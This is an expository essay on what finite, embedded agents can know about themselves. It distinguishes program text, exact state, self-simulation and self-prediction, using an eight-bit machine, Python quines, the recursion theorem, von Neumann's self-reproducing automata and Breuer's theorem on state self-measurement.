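# Self-description and self-simulation in finite agents

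## Four things a finite agent might know about itself

A computer program can analyze programs, including itself, and people reason about their own brains. How complete such self-knowledge can be is a question for computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. It is also a question for physics and philosophy, because any real system has limited matter and time for reasoning about itself. A finite agent is a system with these limits that takes in information, computes and acts, such as a person, an animal or a computer program.

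The question comes up constantly in the study of embedded agents, which are agents that are physically part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to influence, is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and is smaller than it. An external observer is even more detached than Alexei, because it is outside the system and neither its watching nor its predicting affects what the system does.

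Much of the theory of rational action describes Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every environment a computer could produce and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it cannot appear inside any of the environments it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to turn the usual criticisms of AIXI as an embedded agent into theorems. They mainly study a variant that predicts its own actions and observations together, as a single history.

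Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent like Emmy "can't fit inside its own head." The agent is part of its environment, so a model of the environment in every detail would have to include an equally detailed model of the agent, which would take up as much room as the agent itself.

Vladimir Nesov disputed a version of this argument on the AI Alignment Forum. *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (adamShimi, 2020) argued that a perfect model of the world would have to represent itself, that representation would have to represent itself, and so on without end, so no such model can be exact. Nesov objected in the comments that this sounded like a proof that quines do not exist. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own text, which it does by storing part of the text as data and using the data twice. Programmers have written many of them. When adamShimi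 cited Demski and Garrabrant's sentence in support, Nesov called the sentence sloppy, though he granted that the words "in every detail" were useful.

One objection to quines, familiar from older forum threads, is that a quine prints its source code but leaves out the rest of the machine's state at that moment, including the registers, main memory and circuit voltages. johnswentworth, another commenter under adamShimi's post, took a third position, that a world model can contain a copy of itself, much as a quine does, but its owner is too small to expand the whole model and can only work out the parts that a given question requires. On this view, the interesting issue that remains is which questions the model can answer and how fast. adamShimi then conceded having conflated the resources needed to expand such a model with the possibility of defining one.

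### A machine with eight bits

These people are mostly talking about different things, and a very small machine is enough to pull them apart. Give it eight bits of memory. Read as a binary number, the eight bits make a value *m* between 0 and 255. The machine also has a lamp, and it follows this program:

1. Replace *m* by the remainder of 5*m* + 3 after division by 256.
2. Switch the lamp on if *m* is 128 or more, and off otherwise.
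3. Go back to line 1.

One pass through the program is a tick. Suppose *m* starts at 22, which is 00010110 in binary. The first four ticks change it to 113, 56, 27 and then 138, so the lamp stays dark for three ticks and lights on the fourth.

The three lines are the machine's program text, the fixed instructions it follows. They are the same whether *m* is 22 or 138. The machine's exact state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. At the start of a tick, that means the eight bits of memory, so there are 256 possible states. The lamp is not part of the state, because no line reads it. Partway through a tick, the exact state also includes which line comes next.

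Forecasting requires knowing both the program and *m*. Someone who knows only the program, or only that *m* is 27, cannot tell whether the lamp is about to light.

The machine might know its own program text. To do so, it would need to store a record from which the program's three lines could be recovered, in a form the machine could use as data. Following the instructions is not enough, just as a falling stone obeys the law of gravity without containing a copy of it. The record stays correct as long as the program doesn't change.

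A record of the exact state differs from a record of the text because *m* changes at every tick. The record must give all eight bits as they are at that moment. A note that *m* was 27 one tick ago may be good enough for most purposes, but it describes a past state, not the current one. If the record is stored in the machine's own memory, it must also describe itself. People use "self-description" for both a record of the text and a record of the state, which is one source of the confusion.

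The machine might also run itself, which is self-simulation. Starting from its own *m*, it would apply its own rule and get 113, 56, 27 and 138 as results about itself, or only the value for some chosen tick. A full-resolution simulation would have to get every bit right. An agent could store its program text indefinitely and still never have the time or space to run it.

Self-prediction adds a deadline. To predict the lamp at the fourth tick, the machine needs the correct answer, "on", before that tick. A self-simulation that reaches 138 after the lamp has lit is accurate but is not a prediction. However, the answer is only one bit, and the machine may find it by any method. For example, whenever *m* is between 25 and 50, the lamp will be on after the next tick, because 5*m* + 3 is then between 128 and 253. Anyone with that rule can predict the lamp from *m* = 27 without calculating the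 next value of *m*.

An external observer with a pencil can do all four in a couple of minutes: copy out the program, read off the eight bits, do four multiplications, and announce the result before the machine reaches it. This isn't puzzling, because the paper is separate from the machine. Any difficulty for the machine comes from having to do the same work using its own parts and running time, and from the chance that the work may change what the machine is trying to describe or predict.

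### What the parties were arguing about

Once the four abilities are distinguished, the exchange looks less like a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant's phrase "in every detail" and their talk of a self-model as big as the agent make most sense as claims about the agent's exact state, while Nesov's quines concern program text. Demski and Garrabrant do not seem to doubt that an agent can have its own text, since elsewhere in the same work they write out a small agent and a small universe as two programs that refer to each other by quining. They also allow that an agent smaller than the world might contain the right model of it. Such an agent would know the true physics and the initial conditions but could infer the consequences only very approximately. It would have the text and a starting state without the means to run the text in full, which is close to what johnswentworth described.

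The complaint about registers and voltages is also about text and state, and it has some merit. The code of an artificial neural network specifies how the units behave and learn, but explaining why a particular network misread a particular image usually requires looking at the numbers that training left in its memory. One can reply that the complaint proves too much, because there are electrons beneath the voltages and every description stops somewhere. That seems right, and it is a reason to specify which level one means. For the eight-bit machine, that level is the bits. A flicker in voltage too slight to flip a bit does not affect what the machine does next, so it is not part of the exact state.

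Nesov also gave an argument, beyond the one from quines, against inferring that an agent is smaller than the world because it is inside the world. Let A be the text of the agent's program, and let A′ be a different text that behaves in exactly the same way. Let the world be a program W(A′) that contains A′. Then A′ cannot contain the text of W(A′), because W(A′) already contains A′ and the regress would start again. But A can contain it. The agent, written as A, then holds an exact description of the world, and its text is longer than the world's, even though the world contains the agent. The agent need not know at first that A and A′ are equivalent, but it would have to find this out to see the consequences of its actions. Nesov concluded that an exact description is a class of equivalent expressions, some vastly longer than others, so it is unclear what "smaller" should mean.

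The argument looks sound for texts if the world is a finite program, as Nesov assumes, but it does not carry over to exact states. Two programs can give the same outputs while passing through different internal states, so an agent that knows W(A′) knows how it will behave but may still have no record of what is in its own memory.

### Machines that run other machines

Computability theory usually frames these matters in terms of the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape of cells. A head moves along the tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. The table is the program text. The machine's exact state consists of the tape's contents, the head's position, and which of its finitely many internal conditions the machine is in. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can simulate any other. It starts with a description of the other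 machine and that machine's input on its tape, so it can read and act on program text like any other data.

The universal machine is running a simulation here, in the sense that one process simulates another when one can read the successive states of the second off the states of the first. To simulate the eight-bit machine, a universal machine needs eight bits for *m*, about 280 bits for the program (some 35 characters in a terse notation, at eight bits a character), and scratch space to keep its place. It also spends many of its own steps on each simulated tick, because it has to look up the line, multiply and take a remainder. The extra memory and steps are the overhead. An external simulator can be a bigger or faster machine, but an agent that simulates itself has to fit the overhead within its own memory and running time.

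A second standard device, the cellular automaton, gives a simple picture of embeddedness. It is a grid of cells that change in discrete steps, with one fixed rule determining each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, these systems are characterised by complex behaviour that emerges from simple units obeying simple local rules. An agent in such a world would be a pattern of cells, with no line on the grid to show where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

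The example also shows that the boundary between text and state depends on the level of description. The grid's rule is the same inside and outside the agent, so it cannot be what distinguishes this agent from others. The agent's instructions are in the arrangement of its cells, so they are part of the grid's exact state. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in the same memory. A full record of the state would therefore include the text, but the text alone would leave most of the state unspecified.

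### Why it matters that the agent is finite

The eight-bit machine has a fixed memory with 256 possible states, so within 256 ticks it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. (This program goes through all 256 values before it returns to 22.) An external observer could write out a table with 256 rows and use it to answer any question about the machine's future. Counting arguments are strongest here, because *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases.

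Other agents can extend their memory. A person can buy another notebook, and a Turing machine that starts with a finite input has used only finitely many cells at any moment but always has more available. No finite table covers everything such an agent might do. The best-known consequence is the halting problem, which is that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a machine has fixed memory and no outside input, an observer can find out by watching until it stops or repeats a state. Extending memory also makes it less clear what counts as part of the agent. Once a person relies on a notebook, there is a good case for calling it part of the agent, and the agent's exact state then includes the notebook's contents.

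If an agent had infinite memory, available all at once, part of that memory could have room for a record of the whole. Similarly, the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet the two sets match up one to one, and some fractals contain perfect miniature copies of themselves. In a finite memory, a part that leaves anything out has fewer cells than the whole. Demski and Garrabrant's remark about heads depends on that fact, so their argument would not apply to an agent with infinitely many memory cells.

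## Programs that print themselves and machines that copy themselves

When adamShimi worried about a world model that has to represent itself without end, the worry was a version of an old argument against self-description. Set out in steps, the regress argument runs like this:

1. A complete description of a system describes every part of the system.
2. A self-description sits inside the system, so it is one of those parts.
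3. A description can cover a part only by including a passage that spells that part out in full.
4. The self-description must therefore include a passage that spells out the whole self-description. That passage is also inside the system, so it needs a further passage to spell it out, and so on without end.

A finite system has no room for an endless series of passages. The conclusion is that no finite system can hold a complete description of itself.

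*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) makes an argument of this form about the processes inside an agent. It defines an agent as aware of something if the agent observes it and has a predictive model of it. Its proposition on "process self-awareness" is that no process can be aware of itself. If a process were aware of itself, that awareness would be part of the process, so the process would also have to be aware of the awareness, and so on without end. The paper assumes that every process uses at least some minimum amount of computation and that an agent has a limited supply, so the agent could not complete this infinite chain. The paper then derives a theorem that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. If there is a process that no other process is aware of, the theorem holds immediately. If every process has another that is aware of it, then a connected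 group of these processes is itself a larger process, which by the proposition cannot be aware of itself.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's proof, which they label a sketch, has a gap. It assumes that being aware of one's awareness takes additional work. If a single model covered both the process and the modelling, the chain would loop back on itself after one link. They also expect a model to be simpler than the process it models, and a simplified model can describe its own workings briefly or leave them out. Their argument may still hold for a process that has to watch itself in full while it runs, because watching takes time. But a stored description doesn't have to spell out everything it covers, as a 31-character program that prints itself shows.

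### Two quines in Python

Python is a widely used programming language. It treats anything between quotation marks as text to store, without carrying it out. Here is a short quine, which I will call the template quine because it works by filling in a template:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The semicolon after the closing quotation mark separates two instructions, which Python carries out in order.

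1. `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)'` stores the 16 characters between the quotation marks under the name `s`.
2. `print(s%s)` fills in a template and prints the result. The template is the text to the left of the percent sign and the filling is the text to the right. Here both are `s`.

In a template, `%r` marks a gap, which Python fills with the given text, adding the quotation marks it would have in a program. Python also turns `%%` into a single `%`. So it prints `s=`, then the 16 stored characters in quotation marks, then `;print(s`, then `%`, then `s)`, which together match the original program exactly.

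`print(s%s)` uses the stored text twice, as a template that gives instructions for what to write and as data that Python quotes and inserts into the template. The regress stops here because the template marks the place for the stored text and its quotation marks with the two characters `%r`, instead of spelling out all 18 characters.

Another quine runs its stored text as a program, using Python's `exec` command:

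```
s='print("s="+repr(s)+";exec(s)")';exec(s)
```

1. `s='print("s="+repr(s)+";exec(s)")'` stores 30 characters, which happen to form a Python instruction.
2. `exec(s)` makes Python carry out the stored text.
3. The stored instruction joins three pieces and prints them: the characters `s=`, then `repr(s)`, which is the stored text in its quotation marks, then the characters `;exec(s)`.

The output is again the whole program, 42 characters long. The exec quine is longer than the template quine, but it grows more slowly when a programmer adds code for another job. If that code is 1,000 characters long, the template quine grows by about 2,000, because it needs one copy outside the quotation marks to run and another inside as part of its self-description. The exec quine runs the text it stores, so it needs only one copy and grows by about 1,000. A self-description therefore does not have to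 double the size of a program.

The program can also do something with its text other than print it. This variant gathers its own text under the name `t` and counts the characters:

```
s='t="s="+repr(s)+";exec(s)";print(len(t))';exec(s)
```

It prints 51, which is its own length.

### The recursion theorem

The counting program is a simple case of the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states the theorem for Turing machines. For any Turing machine A, there is a Turing machine R that, on every input *w*, behaves as A does when given both R's program text and *w*. One can therefore write A to do any desired job on the assumption that it will receive the program's text as an extra input, and R will do the same job but supply its own text.

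The proof needs one helper machine, F.

1. F takes the text of any machine M and writes out the text of a new machine. The new machine's instructions are: on input *w*, run M on M's own text, call the output *r*, and then run A on *r* and *w*. F only writes these instructions down, so it always finishes.
2. Give F its own text as input. It writes out the text of a machine, and that machine is R. With F in the place of M, R's instructions are: run F on F's own text, call the output *r*, and then run A on *r* and *w*.
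3. Start R on any input *w*. It runs F on F's own text. That is the calculation from step 2, whose output was the text of R, so *r* is the text of R. R then runs A on its own text and *w*.

The text of F is both the program that R runs and the input that R runs it on, much as the template quine has `s` on both sides of the percent sign.

A quine only prints itself, whereas the theorem covers anything a program can do with its own text. If A outputs the text it receives, R is a quine. If A compares that text with *w*, R accepts its own text and rejects everything else. R can also run its own text, though this raises questions of time and memory. Fenner points out that the theorem applies to Turing machines and to any general-purpose language, such as Python, C or Java.

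No procedure can list infinitely many programs that are each the shortest possible for what they do. The proof uses a program that refers only to its own length. Suppose such a procedure existed. By the recursion theorem, one could write a program R that looks up its own length, goes down the list until it finds a longer program, and then imitates that program. R would do the same thing as the listed program while being shorter, so the listed program would not be the shortest after all. Fenner draws the corollary that no program can shrink every program to the shortest one that does the same thing. So even though R can obtain its own text and length, there is no general method for determining whether a shorter program would do the same thing.

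The theorem also extends to pairs. Fenner gives a version, due to the logician Raymond Smullyan, in which two machines do different jobs and each has access to both machines' texts. Demski and Garrabrant's small agent and small universe, which refer to each other by quining, are such a pair. Hartley Rogers proved an equivalent result about rewriting. For any computable procedure that turns programs into programs, some program behaves the same before and after the procedure rewrites it. The program's text may change, but its behaviour is a fixed point, meaning that the procedure leaves it unchanged.

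R computes its own text during the first part of its run. For simplicity, Fenner lets readers picture the text as already on the tape, but no Turing machine starts that way. Fenner also says the theorem refutes an early criticism of artificial intelligence, that humans are self-aware and machines are not, since a machine "can be made self-aware" in this sense. That seems too strong, since R may still have no description of its exact state and no prediction of what it will do next.

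R's text contains the text of F, which is shorter, and R obtains its own text only by computing it, so the proof doesn't need a text that contains itself either. Svozil cautions in *Undecidability everywhere?* that no finite description can contain itself as a proper part, meaning a part that leaves something out. It can contain a name or code for itself, though, because names and codes can be shorter than the things they stand for. Svozil's examples are Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and any book on electromagnetism. Kurt Gödel coded statements about arithmetic as numbers, so that a statement could refer to itself by its number. The book is presumably an example because electromagnetic forces hold its own paper and ink together.

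### What runs the text

A name is useful only if something can look it up. The characters `%r` stand for the stored text because the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, treats them that way. One objection is that a quine's self-description looks incomplete, because the quine prints `exec` and `print` but not the code that makes those words do anything.

A programmer can fill that gap. The standard Python interpreter is itself a program, written mostly in another language, C. A C program could store and print the source code of the interpreter and the Python program along with its own. It could also include the source code of the compiler, the program that translates C for the computer's processor. Each addition makes the quine longer but uses the same trick.

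A quine needs something to run it, however much text is added to it. Even if the added text is an interpreter's source code, that code must itself be run. Another interpreter could run it, but that one would also need something to run it, and the series ends with a physical device that follows instructions because of how it is built. The quine could include a wiring diagram of the device, but storing the diagram would not change how current flows through the wires.

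The physicist Chiara Marletto makes a similar point about living cells in *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014). The recipe from which a cell builds another cell is in one sense incomplete, she writes, because it omits the elementary steps that happen by themselves. She compares this to a car factory. One step in making a car may be to oxidise an aluminium coating, but the factory only has to leave the part exposed to air, so its instructions don't need to include the chemistry of oxidation.

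Whether the missing interpreter matters depends on what the description is for. The program text is enough to reproduce a program on a computer that already runs Python. An agent trying to predict what its own instructions will do also needs to know what they mean, so it has good reason to store a description of its interpreter. The objection is right that the text does not run itself, but the text can still be complete.

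### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what it would take for a machine to build another machine as complicated as itself. The regress seems to threaten here as well. If a machine builds its offspring from instructions, and the offspring needs instructions in order to reproduce, then the instructions apparently have to include instructions for making the instructions. Von Neumann avoided this with a design in four parts:

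- The constructor reads a tape that describes any machine and builds that machine.
- The copier reads any tape and makes a duplicate of it, whatever the tape describes.
- The controller sets the constructor and the copier to work in turn, gives the duplicate tape to the new machine and starts it.
- The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. It does not describe itself.

The constructor first interprets the tape, following its description to build a new constructor, copier and controller that don't yet have a tape. The copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine and starts that machine. The new machine, including its tape, is just like the original and can copy itself in the same way.

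This is the quine's method carried out in hardware. The constructor uses the tape as instructions, and the copier uses it as data. The tape needs no description of itself, because the copier duplicates any tape it receives, however long. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and cells turned out to do something similar. Marletto notes that in a bacterium, ribosomes build proteins by following the instructions in the DNA, while other enzymes copy the DNA unit by unit, regardless of what it codes for. The arrangement also limits the damage from mistakes. If a cell builds one of its parts badly, its descendants do not inherit the fault, because they build their own parts from the DNA. They do inherit uncorrected mistakes in copying the DNA, which supply the variation that natural selection acts on.

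To make the design exact, von Neumann placed it in a cellular automaton with 29 possible states for each cell. The tape is a line of cells. The machine extends an arm into empty parts of the grid and sets the cells there one at a time. The tape describes the arrangement of the machine's cells but not the grid's rule, which already applies wherever the offspring is built. The rule plays the same role here as the interpreter does for a quine.

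Von Neumann died before finishing the details, and Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966. Umberto Pesavento, working with Renato Nobili, produced the first working implementation in 1994. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes how the machine uses one tape in two ways. While building, it reads the tape in groups of five bits. A group may encode the state of a new cell or a movement of the arm, and the group 11011 signals the start of the next phase. While copying, the machine reproduces the tape bit by bit and tracks the groups only to detect 11011. Reading turns every bit into a 1, so the machine has to restore each bit before moving on.

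Pesavento's machine goes over its tape several times. It finds where to put the copy, measures the tape's length, copies the tape, and then builds and starts the offspring. Von Neumann's machine builds the offspring before copying the tape. Both orders work equally well because neither step uses the other's product.

Others have since built smaller and larger machines on the same plan. Nobili and Pesavento added three states to von Neumann's 29 so that signals could cross each other easily. William Buckley published a replicator in 2008 that keeps to the original 29, and in 2012 Adam Goucher and Buckley published a much more compact one using 32 states. Edgar Codd designed a self-reproducing computer in 1968 for a grid with only eight states per cell, and Tim Hutton first implemented it about forty years later.

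| Machine | States per cell | Cells in body | Cells in tape | Steps to replicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1994 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |
| Codd's design, built by Hutton | 8 | over 45 million | 208 million | about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

In every case the tape is longer than the body. In Pesavento's machine it is 23 times as long, because specifying each body cell takes five tape cells and encoding the arm's movements takes more. A description inside a system can therefore be much bigger than the part it describes. The tape cannot hold a written-out description of both the body and itself, but the machine does not need one to copy itself.

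A machine can also have a complete description of itself but take impractically long to use it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, reports that the computers available to Pesavento were not powerful enough to simulate the whole replication. At 1,000 steps a second, it would have taken two years. In 2008 a faster algorithm for these grids became available in Golly, a program for running cellular automata, and an ordinary desktop computer can now run the replication in minutes. Golly includes the 1994 machine and several of its relatives as ready-made patterns.

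*Codd's Self-Replicating Computer* (Hutton, 2010) reports that Codd's machine has 284 million cells and would need about 1,000 years to replicate, even with Golly running it at 50 million steps a second. The body alone is 22,254 cells wide and 55,601 high. Hutton found several errors in the original design and corrected them with small changes, so Codd was right that such a machine is possible with eight states. The machine's size comes more from its particular design than from having few states. John Devore modified Codd's rules in 1973 and got a self-reproducing machine of under 95,000 cells, also with eight states. In 1984 Christopher Langton made a loop of 86 cells that reproduces itself but cannot build anything else. Most of the larger machines' size comes from the ability to build whatever the tape describes.

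### Does quantum physics allow it?

Von Neumann chose the rule of his grid, so his design's success there does not show whether the laws of physics would permit anything similar. The physicist Eugene Wigner argued in 1961 that, according to quantum theory, they almost certainly would not (*The Probability of the Existence of a Self-Reproducing Unit*, reprinted as Wigner, 1997).

Wigner compared the number of equations that self-reproduction must satisfy with the number of unknowns. Suppose it takes *N* numbers to specify the quantum state of an organism. The organism starts out surrounded by food, and afterwards there are two organisms and some leftovers, whose state takes *K* numbers. The combined state of the two organisms and the leftovers has *N*²*K* components, and the law of motion has to produce the right value for each, so there are *N*²*K* equations. The unknowns are the *N* numbers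 for the organism, the *K* for the leftovers, and the *NK* for the food, which contains the material for both the new organism and the leftovers. If *N* and *K* are each 1,000, there are a billion equations and about a million unknowns.

Wigner then assumed that the law of motion for such a complicated system is effectively a random matrix, the kind of assumption from which von Neumann had derived the second law of thermodynamics. With a random matrix, nothing makes the surplus equations agree with one another, and *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) quotes Wigner as saying "it would be a miracle" if they did. It also quotes his admission that the argument is "not truly conclusive". Wigner suggested that quantum mechanics would need to change before it could account for life.

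The random matrix is the weak point of the counting argument. Fong (1966), in *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?*, noted that DNA does not copy itself directly. Each of its two strands, A and B, serves as a template for the other. Fong granted that the chance of A producing A directly is tiny. But if the strands' shapes fit, the chance of A producing B and the chance of B producing A can both be close to one, so the chance of both steps happening is also close to one. Averaging over all conceivable interactions hides the few special ones that life uses. Fong also reported an earlier counterexample from Ageno (1965). Neutrons multiply in nuclear fission, which the counting argument would seem to make just as unlikely.

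Wigner inferred from the counting that the laws of physics would have to be tailored to permit self-reproduction. In *Constructor theory of life*, published in a journal in 2015, Marletto replies that the same counting would rule out every specialised construction, because very few of the possible laws of motion turn any given raw material into any given complicated product. By the same reasoning, a car factory, for example, would need laws of physics tailored to cars.

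She explains the mistake by pointing out that a process can be extremely untypical mathematically without the laws of physics containing a design for it. The whole transformation from food to organism is untypical, but it breaks down into small steps, such as attaching one molecule to another, that are not specific to the organism. The order of the steps is specific to the organism, and the recipe stores that order. Ordinary laws together with a detailed recipe can do what Wigner thought required specially designed laws. The recipe does not need a designer, since evolution can build it up from crude replicators simple enough to form by chance.

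Marletto backs this up with a quantum version of von Neumann's design. The recipe is a row of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, each set to 0 or 1. To copy the recipe, the model applies a standard operation to each qubit and a blank one beside it, flipping the blank from 0 to 1 if the original is 1. To build the new body, it applies a series of operations that depend on the recipe. Both processes are compatible with quantum theory and can be broken into elementary operations. The model shows that self-reproduction is possible, and I think this answers Wigner's claim that it is nearly impossible. It does not address how likely life was to begin.

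She also makes a stronger claim, that accurate self-reproduction *requires* von Neumann's arrangement if the laws of physics contain no designs for organisms. Bodies wear out, so an accurate reproducer has to keep making new ones. The recipe is in neither the laws nor the raw materials, so it must be stored, and the machine must be able to copy it piece by piece. The pieces have to be digital because errors would be undetectable if every intermediate value were legitimate. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) repeat the claim in a part they describe as more speculative, and suggest that it may eventually lead to experiments. The claim applies only where accuracy can be improved without limit, since short strands of RNA can copy themselves badly with no separate body.

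A different quantum objection does identify a real limit. In *Quantum mechanical Universal constructor*, Pati and Braunstein considered a machine that could duplicate any quantum state along with a program describing it. Like von Neumann, they had a separate unit copy the program to avoid the regress. Quantum theory measures how alike two states are by their overlap, which is 0 for states that an observer can tell apart perfectly and has size 1 for identical states. The laws of motion never change this overlap. Suppose two different states have overlap *a* and their programs have overlap *b*. Before duplication, the combined overlap is *ab*. Afterwards, there are two copies of each state and its program, so the combined overlap is *a*²*b*²*c*, where *c* is the overlap of the machine's control unit in the two cases and is never larger than 1 in size. For different states, *ab* and *a*²*b*²*c*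 can be equal only if *a* or *b* is 0.

If *a* is 0, the states are perfectly distinguishable, like the 0 and 1 of an ordinary bit, and a finite machine can duplicate them. A machine that could copy all quantum states would need *b* to be 0 for every pair of programs whose states overlap. There are infinitely many such states, so it would need an infinite store of programs. Pati and Braunstein concluded that no finite machine can reliably reproduce arbitrary quantum states. They also claimed that a quantum-mechanical organism cannot replicate itself.

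Marletto accepts that nothing can copy arbitrary quantum states but denies that organisms need to. They do not have to be able to build everything or reproduce their exact state. A bacterium passes on the property of being a certain kind of bacterium, and an enormous number of different quantum states have that property. A daughter cell gets a copy of its mother's genes and a working set of parts, but the molecules are in quite different positions.

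## Recording one's own exact state

Recording its own exact state is harder for an agent than recording only its program text, because the exact state covers all of the agent's memory, including the part that holds the record. A bacterium can reproduce without keeping any such record of where its molecules are.

### Counting states and reports

Suppose a machine has *n* bits of state and reserves *r* of them, fewer than *n*, for a report on its entire state. Because the report is shorter than the state, a reader needs a decoder, a fixed rule that turns any string of *r* bits into a string of *n* bits. The report is exact if the decoder's output matches every bit of the machine's state, including the report itself.

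1. A string of *r* bits has 2ʳ possible values.
2. The decoder is fixed, so it turns each value into a single string of *n* bits.
3. A report with that value can be exactly right only if the machine's state is that string. Each value is therefore right in at most one state.
4. The machine has 2ⁿ possible states, and its reports are right in at most 2ʳ of them. That is a share of 2ʳ⁻ⁿ.

If the eight-bit machine uses five bits for its report, the report can be right in at most 32 of the 256 states, or one in eight. If a million-bit machine's report is ten bits shorter than its state, the report can be right in at most 2⁻¹⁰ of the states, about one in a thousand, even though it is only 0.001% shorter than the state.

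The decoder can be arbitrarily large, slow and sophisticated, provided that its only information about the current state comes from the report. For the eight-bit machine, reporting the time instead of the state saves no space. Someone who knows the machine's program and its starting value of 22 can work out *m* from the number of ticks so far, but the machine goes through 256 values before it repeats, so the tick number also takes eight bits.

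A badly chosen decoder does worse than the bound. If the report is the first five bits of the state, a decoder that adds 000 at the end is right in all 32 states that end in 000, which is the best possible. A decoder that puts 000 in front of the report is right only when all eight bits are 0, and one that flips the five bits before adding 000 at the end is never right.

With the best of these decoders, the machine's first five bits happen to give an exact report on its second tick, when *m* is 56 (00111000 in binary), and on every eighth tick after that. In between, the report is off by at most 7, so it would still be useful to someone who needed only a rough value.

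### States that describe themselves

The report succeeds in those 32 states because the rest of the memory is predictable. The same is true of a million-bit memory that holds a thousand-bit report followed by 999,000 zeros. A decoder can copy out the report and then write the zeros. The report doesn't have to describe itself because the decoder already has a copy of it, much as a quine uses its stored text twice. The memory could also hold alternating 0s and 1s or the binary digits of π instead of zeros, since a short rule generates each.

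A string is compressible if it has a shorter exact description. Most strings have none, since the count above shows that no decoder can save ten bits on more than one string in 1,024.

Before it starts, Pesavento's self-reproducing machine is a much more elaborate self-describing state. Its tape describes its body, so a decoder could reconstruct the machine's exact state by drawing the body from that description, drawing the tape next to it, and leaving the rest of the grid blank. Once the machine is running, signals move through the body and reading temporarily changes the tape, so the tape no longer describes the machine's current state, though it still describes how to build the machine.

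The rest of the memory does not have to be simple, either. Suppose the decoder copies the five report bits and then repeats the first three. The report in the state 10110101 is then exactly right, because the state's last three bits match its first three. For any values of the last three bits, some report describes the whole machine correctly. Similarly, an agent could work in one half of its memory and keep an up-to-date copy of that half in the other. The copy would be enough to recover the agent's whole state, so a complete record can fit inside the agent.

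An agent that records its own exact state has less room for other information. If the decoder can recover the other *n* − *r* bits from the report, those bits cannot store anything that isn't already in the report. A machine that always stayed in self-describing states would in effect have only *r* bits of memory. The million-bit agent with a mirrored memory can hold only half a million bits of independent information, and fewer once the machinery that keeps the copy up to date is counted.

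When *r* equals *n*, the bound no longer rules anything out. The whole memory counts as the report, the decoder returns it unchanged, and the report is correct in all 2ⁿ states. But a stone describes itself in this sense too, because the arrangement of its atoms is already its exact state. The machine can't consult this record because it has no memory left over for doing so, and its next step overwrites the record along with everything else.

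### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer, whether a person or a measuring device, can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result does not depend on counting the system's bits, which is not always possible for physical systems.

The theorem concerns what an observer can infer about the whole system from its own state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* describes the map Breuer used to express this. It takes any set of observer states to the set of system states compatible with the observer being in one of the given states after the measurement. The map uses sets because a reading such as "the pointer is at 3" fits many different arrangements of the pointer's atoms.

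For example, treat the first five bits of the eight-bit machine as the observer and all eight as the system. If the observer's state is 00111, the system's value is between 56 and 63, so the map gives eight candidates. If we know only that the observer's state is either 00111 or 01000, there are sixteen candidates, from 56 to 71.

The argument needs three assumptions:

- Each state of the whole system fixes a state of the observer, because the observer is part of the system. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, calls this the restricted state.
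- The observer has only its own present state to go on, and its inferences never exclude the state that the system is really in.
- At least two different states of the system have the same restricted state. This is the sense in which the observer is smaller than the system.

The proof is then short.

1. Choose two different system states, *s* and *t*, that leave the observer in the same state, *o*.
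2. When the system is in *s*, the observer is in *o*, so the candidates for *o* must include *s*.
3. When the system is in *t*, the observer is again in *o*, so the candidates for *o* must include *t*.
4. The map gives *o* only one set of candidates, which contains both *s* and *t*. The observer cannot tell them apart. Taking a larger set of observer states that includes *o* doesn't help, because it can only add candidates.

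The proof compares the state of the whole with the state of a part at one moment. It uses no law of motion, so it holds whether the next state follows with certainty or by chance. In classical physics, a state is a list of positions and velocities, and the restricted state is that list without the entries for anything outside the observer. As Mayburov explains, the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole, so some different states of the whole must look the same to it.

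Quantum theory has its own way of finding the restricted state, which gives a more striking example. Two qubits can be in a joint state in which measuring each gives the same result, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two such states are (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2. A suitable measurement on both qubits together can always distinguish these states, but no measurement on just one qubit gives any information about which state the pair is in. If one of the qubits is the observer, or part of it, the difference lies in the relation between the observer and the outside world. Breuer drew the corollary that observers cannot measure correlations of this kind, known as EPR correlations after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, between themselves and an outside system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a second apparatus that observes both can measure them.

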